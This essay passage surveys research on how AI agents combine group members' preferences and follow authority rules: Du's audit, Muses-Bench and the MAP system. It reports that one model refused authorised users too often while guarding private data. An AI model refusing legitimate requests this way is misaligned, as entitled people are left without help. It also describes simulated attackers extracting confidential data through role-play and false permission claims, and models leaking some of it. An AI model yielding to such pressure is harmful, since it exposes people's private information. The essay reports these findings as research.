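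The scoring was generous in that a model needed to name only one of the items tied for first place, and the scoring did not penalize wrong ones. This probably helped Mistral, which named an average of 3.8 items when there were 2.9 winners on average.

Newer models do much better on small problems. In the August paper *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) audited GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model applied the additive rule and least misery to 250 sets of ratings, and all 1,500 answers were correct. But each set had only ten ratings, from two people rating five options. That was the smallest size in the 2025 study, so the audit doesn't show how these models perform on hundreds of ratings.

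An agent that can run code can apply any of these rules to any number of ratings in a few lines, instead of doing the arithmetic itself. If it has the right ratings and the right rule, this step should no longer be an obstacle.

### Choosing a rule when nobody names one

Most of Du's audit used sets of ratings for which the additive rule and least misery pick different options. In this one, the two people rated five options from 0 to 10:

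| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asking | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C, while the least misery and Nash rules pick D. Under the Nash rule, the product of the ratings is 16 for D and 9 for C. When Du told the models to combine the ratings in any reasonable way, GPT and Qwen recommended C because it had the highest combined rating, and Claude recommended D because it had the highest minimum. Both answers are reasonable, but the person asking rates D at 4 and C at only 1.

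Earlier evidence suggested that models mostly add ratings up. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues gave four small models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups of four and asked for a top ten for each group, without naming a rule. They compared each list with the lists that four rules would produce, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. Three of the models came closest to the additive rule overall. Llama 3.1 scored 0.92 against it with 25 items and 0.77 with 75, while random lists scored 0.67 and 0.41. Gemma 3 came closest to the most-pleasure rule.

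These scores don't show which rule a model was using, if any, because the rules often favour the same items. Llama's lists for 25 items, for example, also scored 0.88 against the "most pleasure" rule and 0.82 against the "least misery" rule.

The models' explanations didn't settle the question either. Most mentioned averaging, which gives the same order as adding when everyone has rated everything. But with 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it, and only 21% mentioned averaging. With 75 items, 75% of Llama's explanations mentioned similarity between users or items. Mistral NeMo's explanations mentioned diversity 11% of the time with 25 items and 64% of the time with 75. The items had names like "Item_12", so the model had no information except the ratings for judging a list's diversity. Members therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to learn how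 it weighed their preferences. They could more easily check a table of totals and lowest ratings.

Du's audit shows more clearly which rule the models' recommendations matched, because the additive and least-misery rules always disagreed in its main cases. It used 600 such cases with randomly generated ratings and 600 with real film ratings from pairs of MovieLens users. The table shows how often each model's recommendation matched the additive rule. Nearly all the other recommendations matched least misery.

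| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, told to choose | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

With random ratings and no instruction, GPT's choices almost always matched the additive rule, while Claude's matched least misery more than half the time. GPT's tendency to follow the additive rule largely disappeared with film ratings. One speculative explanation is that real ratings vary less, so the film with the highest total often leads by only half a star and the safer film looks more attractive. However, Qwen's figure hardly changed between the two kinds of ratings.

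Telling the models to choose made Claude and Qwen more likely to match the additive rule. It made GPT less likely to match the rule with random ratings and had little effect on GPT with film ratings. The instruction also asked for a brief explanation, which may account for part of the change.

The models weren't fully consistent either. When Du repeated an identical prompt, GPT's choice changed in 8.0% of cases, Qwen's in 10.0% and Claude's in 20.4%. Presenting the options as restaurants instead of abstract choices changed GPT's choice in 15.2% of cases and Qwen's in 17.6%. Claude's changed in 20.0%, about as often as when the prompt stayed the same. Choosing between two options by coin toss would change the choice half the time, so the models were responding to the ratings. Still, a member who dislikes Claude's answer would have a fair chance of getting a different one by asking again.

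A developer can avoid most of this variation by naming a rule in the prompt, since all three models then picked the right option every time. The system in Waterschoot and colleagues' later study uses ordinary code to calculate what each of six rules would recommend for a group, then scores those recommendations. In both cases, somebody can find out which rule produced the recommendation.

### Who gets to choose the rule

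Du also tested whether models would leave the choice of rule to the people concerned. Each model saw every set of ratings three times, with a different request each time. One request asked only for a joint recommendation. Another told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if different reasonable approaches would lead to different choices. The third told the model to pick a reasonable approach itself.

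The first three columns of figures show how often each model recommended a single option when the two rules disagreed. The last two cover easier cases, in which the user had also kept the choice of rule for themselves.

| Model | Nobody said who decides | User kept the choice | Model told to choose | User kept the choice, same favourite | User kept the choice, rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
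| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% | 82.8% | 20.3% |

When the user kept the choice, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 cases. In almost all the others, they explained which approach would lead to which option and asked the user to decide. This partly tests obedience, since they were following an explicit instruction, but they also had to recognise when the instruction applied, and they usually did. When both people had the same favourite, there was nothing to trade off, and GPT and Claude almost always recommended it. Qwen did not in about one case in six.

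The last column is harder to judge. It covers cases where the two people had different favourites but the additive rule and least misery picked the same option. GPT almost never recommended that option. A third rule, such as most pleasure, could have picked a different one, so GPT was not necessarily being overcautious.

People in a group chat rarely say who should decide how to combine their preferences, so the first column probably best reflects ordinary use. In that column, the models nearly always chose the method for them. This is often what people want. Someone who asks for a film doesn't want an explanation of aggregation rules, and a poor choice wastes only one evening. For a shared holiday, the agent could recommend D and add a sentence saying that C has a higher total but suits one person badly, so that members can object before anyone pays.

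Returning the choice to "the user" is also a problem when there are several users. In Du's prompts, one person asked on behalf of both. In the example, that person prefers D by 3 points and the other prefers C by 5. If the agent asks only the first person which rule to use, that person can get D by asking for least misery. A shared agent should ask both of them, preferably before they know which option each rule would pick, since otherwise their argument about rules may just be an argument about C and D.

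The audit also left out much of what makes a group chat difficult. Both people's ratings were complete and on the same scale, and neither person could gain by writing more firmly. Earlier tests suggest that firmer wording can sway a model.

### What OpenAI tells its models

A model's developer can also influence whose request it follows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. The October 2025 version sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from an application's developer, then instructions from users. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

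The rule that a later user message overrides an earlier one works well for one person. If John asks for a thriller and then for a comedy, he has probably changed his mind. But if John asks for a thriller and Mary then asks for a comedy, both messages are at the user level, so the rule, applied literally, would discard John's request in favor of Mary's. Some memory systems have the same problem when they overwrite one member's preference with another's.

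OpenAI also tells its models to look beyond the literal wording of a request to its intent and context, and to consider the plausible preferences of everyone with a stake in it. A model that does this should understand that Mary is stating her own wish, not correcting John's. But the model has to infer this, and a developer building a group assistant can give it a clearer instruction, such as to treat members' requests equally and ask when they conflict. No member could cancel that instruction with another message, because developers rank above users.

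For tasks with several steps, such as booking a trip, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a scope, which covers what the model may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Only the original user or the developer can approve a change to the scope. If John has authorised £100 for dinner, a literal reading would stop Adam from raising the limit to £200, even if Adam is paying. The scope rule therefore favours whoever set up the task, while the rule about conflicting messages favours whoever spoke last. A group might reasonably want neither rule and instead require everyone's approval for any change that costs them money.

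OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests fits the middle course suggested above for the holiday. Under this guidance, a model should avoid trivial questions, make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and take more care with actions that are hard to undo.

### Following set rules about authority

Workplaces often have rules about whose request takes priority and who may see what. Yang and colleagues used a three-part benchmark, Muses-Bench, to test whether models follow such rules. Because they fixed the right answers in advance, the benchmark measures compliance with stated rules, not how a model would weigh the tastes of members with equal standing.

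**Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might tell the assistant to halt work on a new product while an engineer asks it to continue. The model has to decide which requests to accept, given each person's authority on a scale from 1 to 10 and the organisation's overall aim, and then carry them out. If $A$ is the set of requests the model accepts and $V$ is the set it should accept, its selection score is

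$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

For example, if an agent should accept three requests but accepts two of them and one it should have rejected, it scores $4/6$, or about 67%. A separate score measures whether the agent carries out the accepted requests correctly, for instance by keeping a report under 100 words.

**Private information.** The model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It must answer people who are allowed to see the information, such as the head of human resources, and refuse everyone else. Some simulated users try to get the information by pressuring the model, role-playing or falsely claiming permission. One score measures how well the model protects the information, and another measures how well it serves authorized users.

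In a scheduling task, the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. People may not say when they are free unless the model asks, so it has to keep track of who has answered. It fails if it never settles on a time or picks one that somebody can't make.

The table gives the scores, out of 100, of four strong models and the weakest of the 26 tested.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised people | Scheduling |
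|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models identify well which requests take priority, but most models carry out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

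The disagreement may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Yang and colleagues reran the conflict cases with four older models, showing each model only one senior person's request. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other people's messages seem to reduce some models' accuracy and improve that of others.

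The study also tested whether models rely on job titles instead of the stated rules. When the prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models did about as well as before. A household assistant that relied on roles in the same way might defer to whoever sounds like the parent, even if the family had told it to treat everyone equally.

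Some models protect private information mainly by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing, but it often refused people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. A shared agent faces a subtler version of this problem when Mary tells it privately that she can't stand Adam's favourite director. It should take her dislike into account when choosing a film, without revealing why it passed over Adam's suggestion.

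The presence of other users also affected privacy, but the effect differed between models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points over a conversation when it was alone with an attacker and by 20.2 points when other users were present. GPT-5.2 did better with others present, leaking information in none of those conversations, compared with 32% when it was alone with the attacker. A developer can't assume that a model that protects private information in one-on-one conversations will also protect it in a group.

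Scheduling gives the clearest evidence that keeping track of several people is hard in itself. In another version of the test, a single organiser answered for everyone using their calendars. The constraints were the same, but the four older models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 66.4% to 89.7% when people gave their availability at the start. A shared agent might get some of this benefit by collecting everyone's preferences into one list before choosing.

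The absolute scores are less reliable because language models simulated the users. When Yang and colleagues switched to a weaker model for this role, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points.

Even in scheduling, where everyone has equal weight, the model only has to find a time that all the required people can make, without weighing Adam's slight preference for Tuesday against Mary's strong preference for Thursday. Yang and colleagues also warn against copying their ranking by seniority into real products, since it could reinforce existing power inequalities. They would base authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and let users contest the assistant's decisions.

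### Letting members correct the plan

Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, built a system that gives members more control over how it settles conflicts. They adapted its three stages from a method that mediators use to resolve disputes between people:

1. In the reflection stage, the system gathers everyone's preferences and schedules. One language-model agent breaks the request into smaller questions, such as what a particular person is doing on Monday, and another looks up the answers in documents that the members have supplied.
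2. In the analysis stage, a third agent, the planner, drafts a plan and resolves any conflicts it finds. It can also explain which preferences it considered and why it settled a conflict as it did.
3. In the feedback stage, users correct the plan, change their preferences or suggest another way to resolve a conflict. The planner then revises it.

Lee and colleagues compared MAP with a single GPT-4 agent in three scenarios, each with three imaginary people, 60 preferences and schedule entries, and 12 conflicts. The single agent took account of only about half the entries, and in its worst scenario it resolved about 30% of the conflicts. MAP did much better on both measures. The researcher who designed the scenarios also wrote the reference answers, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current assistants. But the comparison shows why the reflection stage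 matters, because an agent that has overlooked Mary's preference can't notice that it conflicts with John's.

The scenarios also show that the outcome depends heavily on the rule for settling conflicts. When booking meeting rooms, the system put client consultations first. In a care home, it gave priority to residents in alphabetical order, which is easy to check but would favour the same people every day. In a shared house, the housemates were to discuss conflicts over the temperature among themselves.

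In the user study, 12 people each used the system to make weekly plans in two of the three scenarios, and Lee and colleagues then interviewed them. Ten thought AI was suited to finding and resolving conflicts, partly because they found it tiring to do themselves. Eight valued being able to question the plan and correct it. But participants were planning for imaginary people, so none of them had to accept a decision that went against them or face a disappointed housemate.

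Seven participants reported problems, such as missed preferences or conflicts that the system had resolved inconsistently. One complained that sometimes "it followed my preferences at the expense of my roommate's" and at other times it did the reverse. The participant couldn't predict whose preferences the system would follow, although alternating could be fair if it were taking turns. Du's audit suggests that newer models may cause similar frustration if nobody gives them a rule, since the same request can produce a different choice the next time.

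Participants wanted the system to show which preferences it had used, which it had missed and where it was unsure. Lee and colleagues suggest adding formal verification, in which software checks each plan against the housemates' stated requirements. This could catch a room booked twice or a forgotten allergy. The software could also check whether a plan treats the housemates fairly, but only if they first agreed on a rule for settling conflicts.
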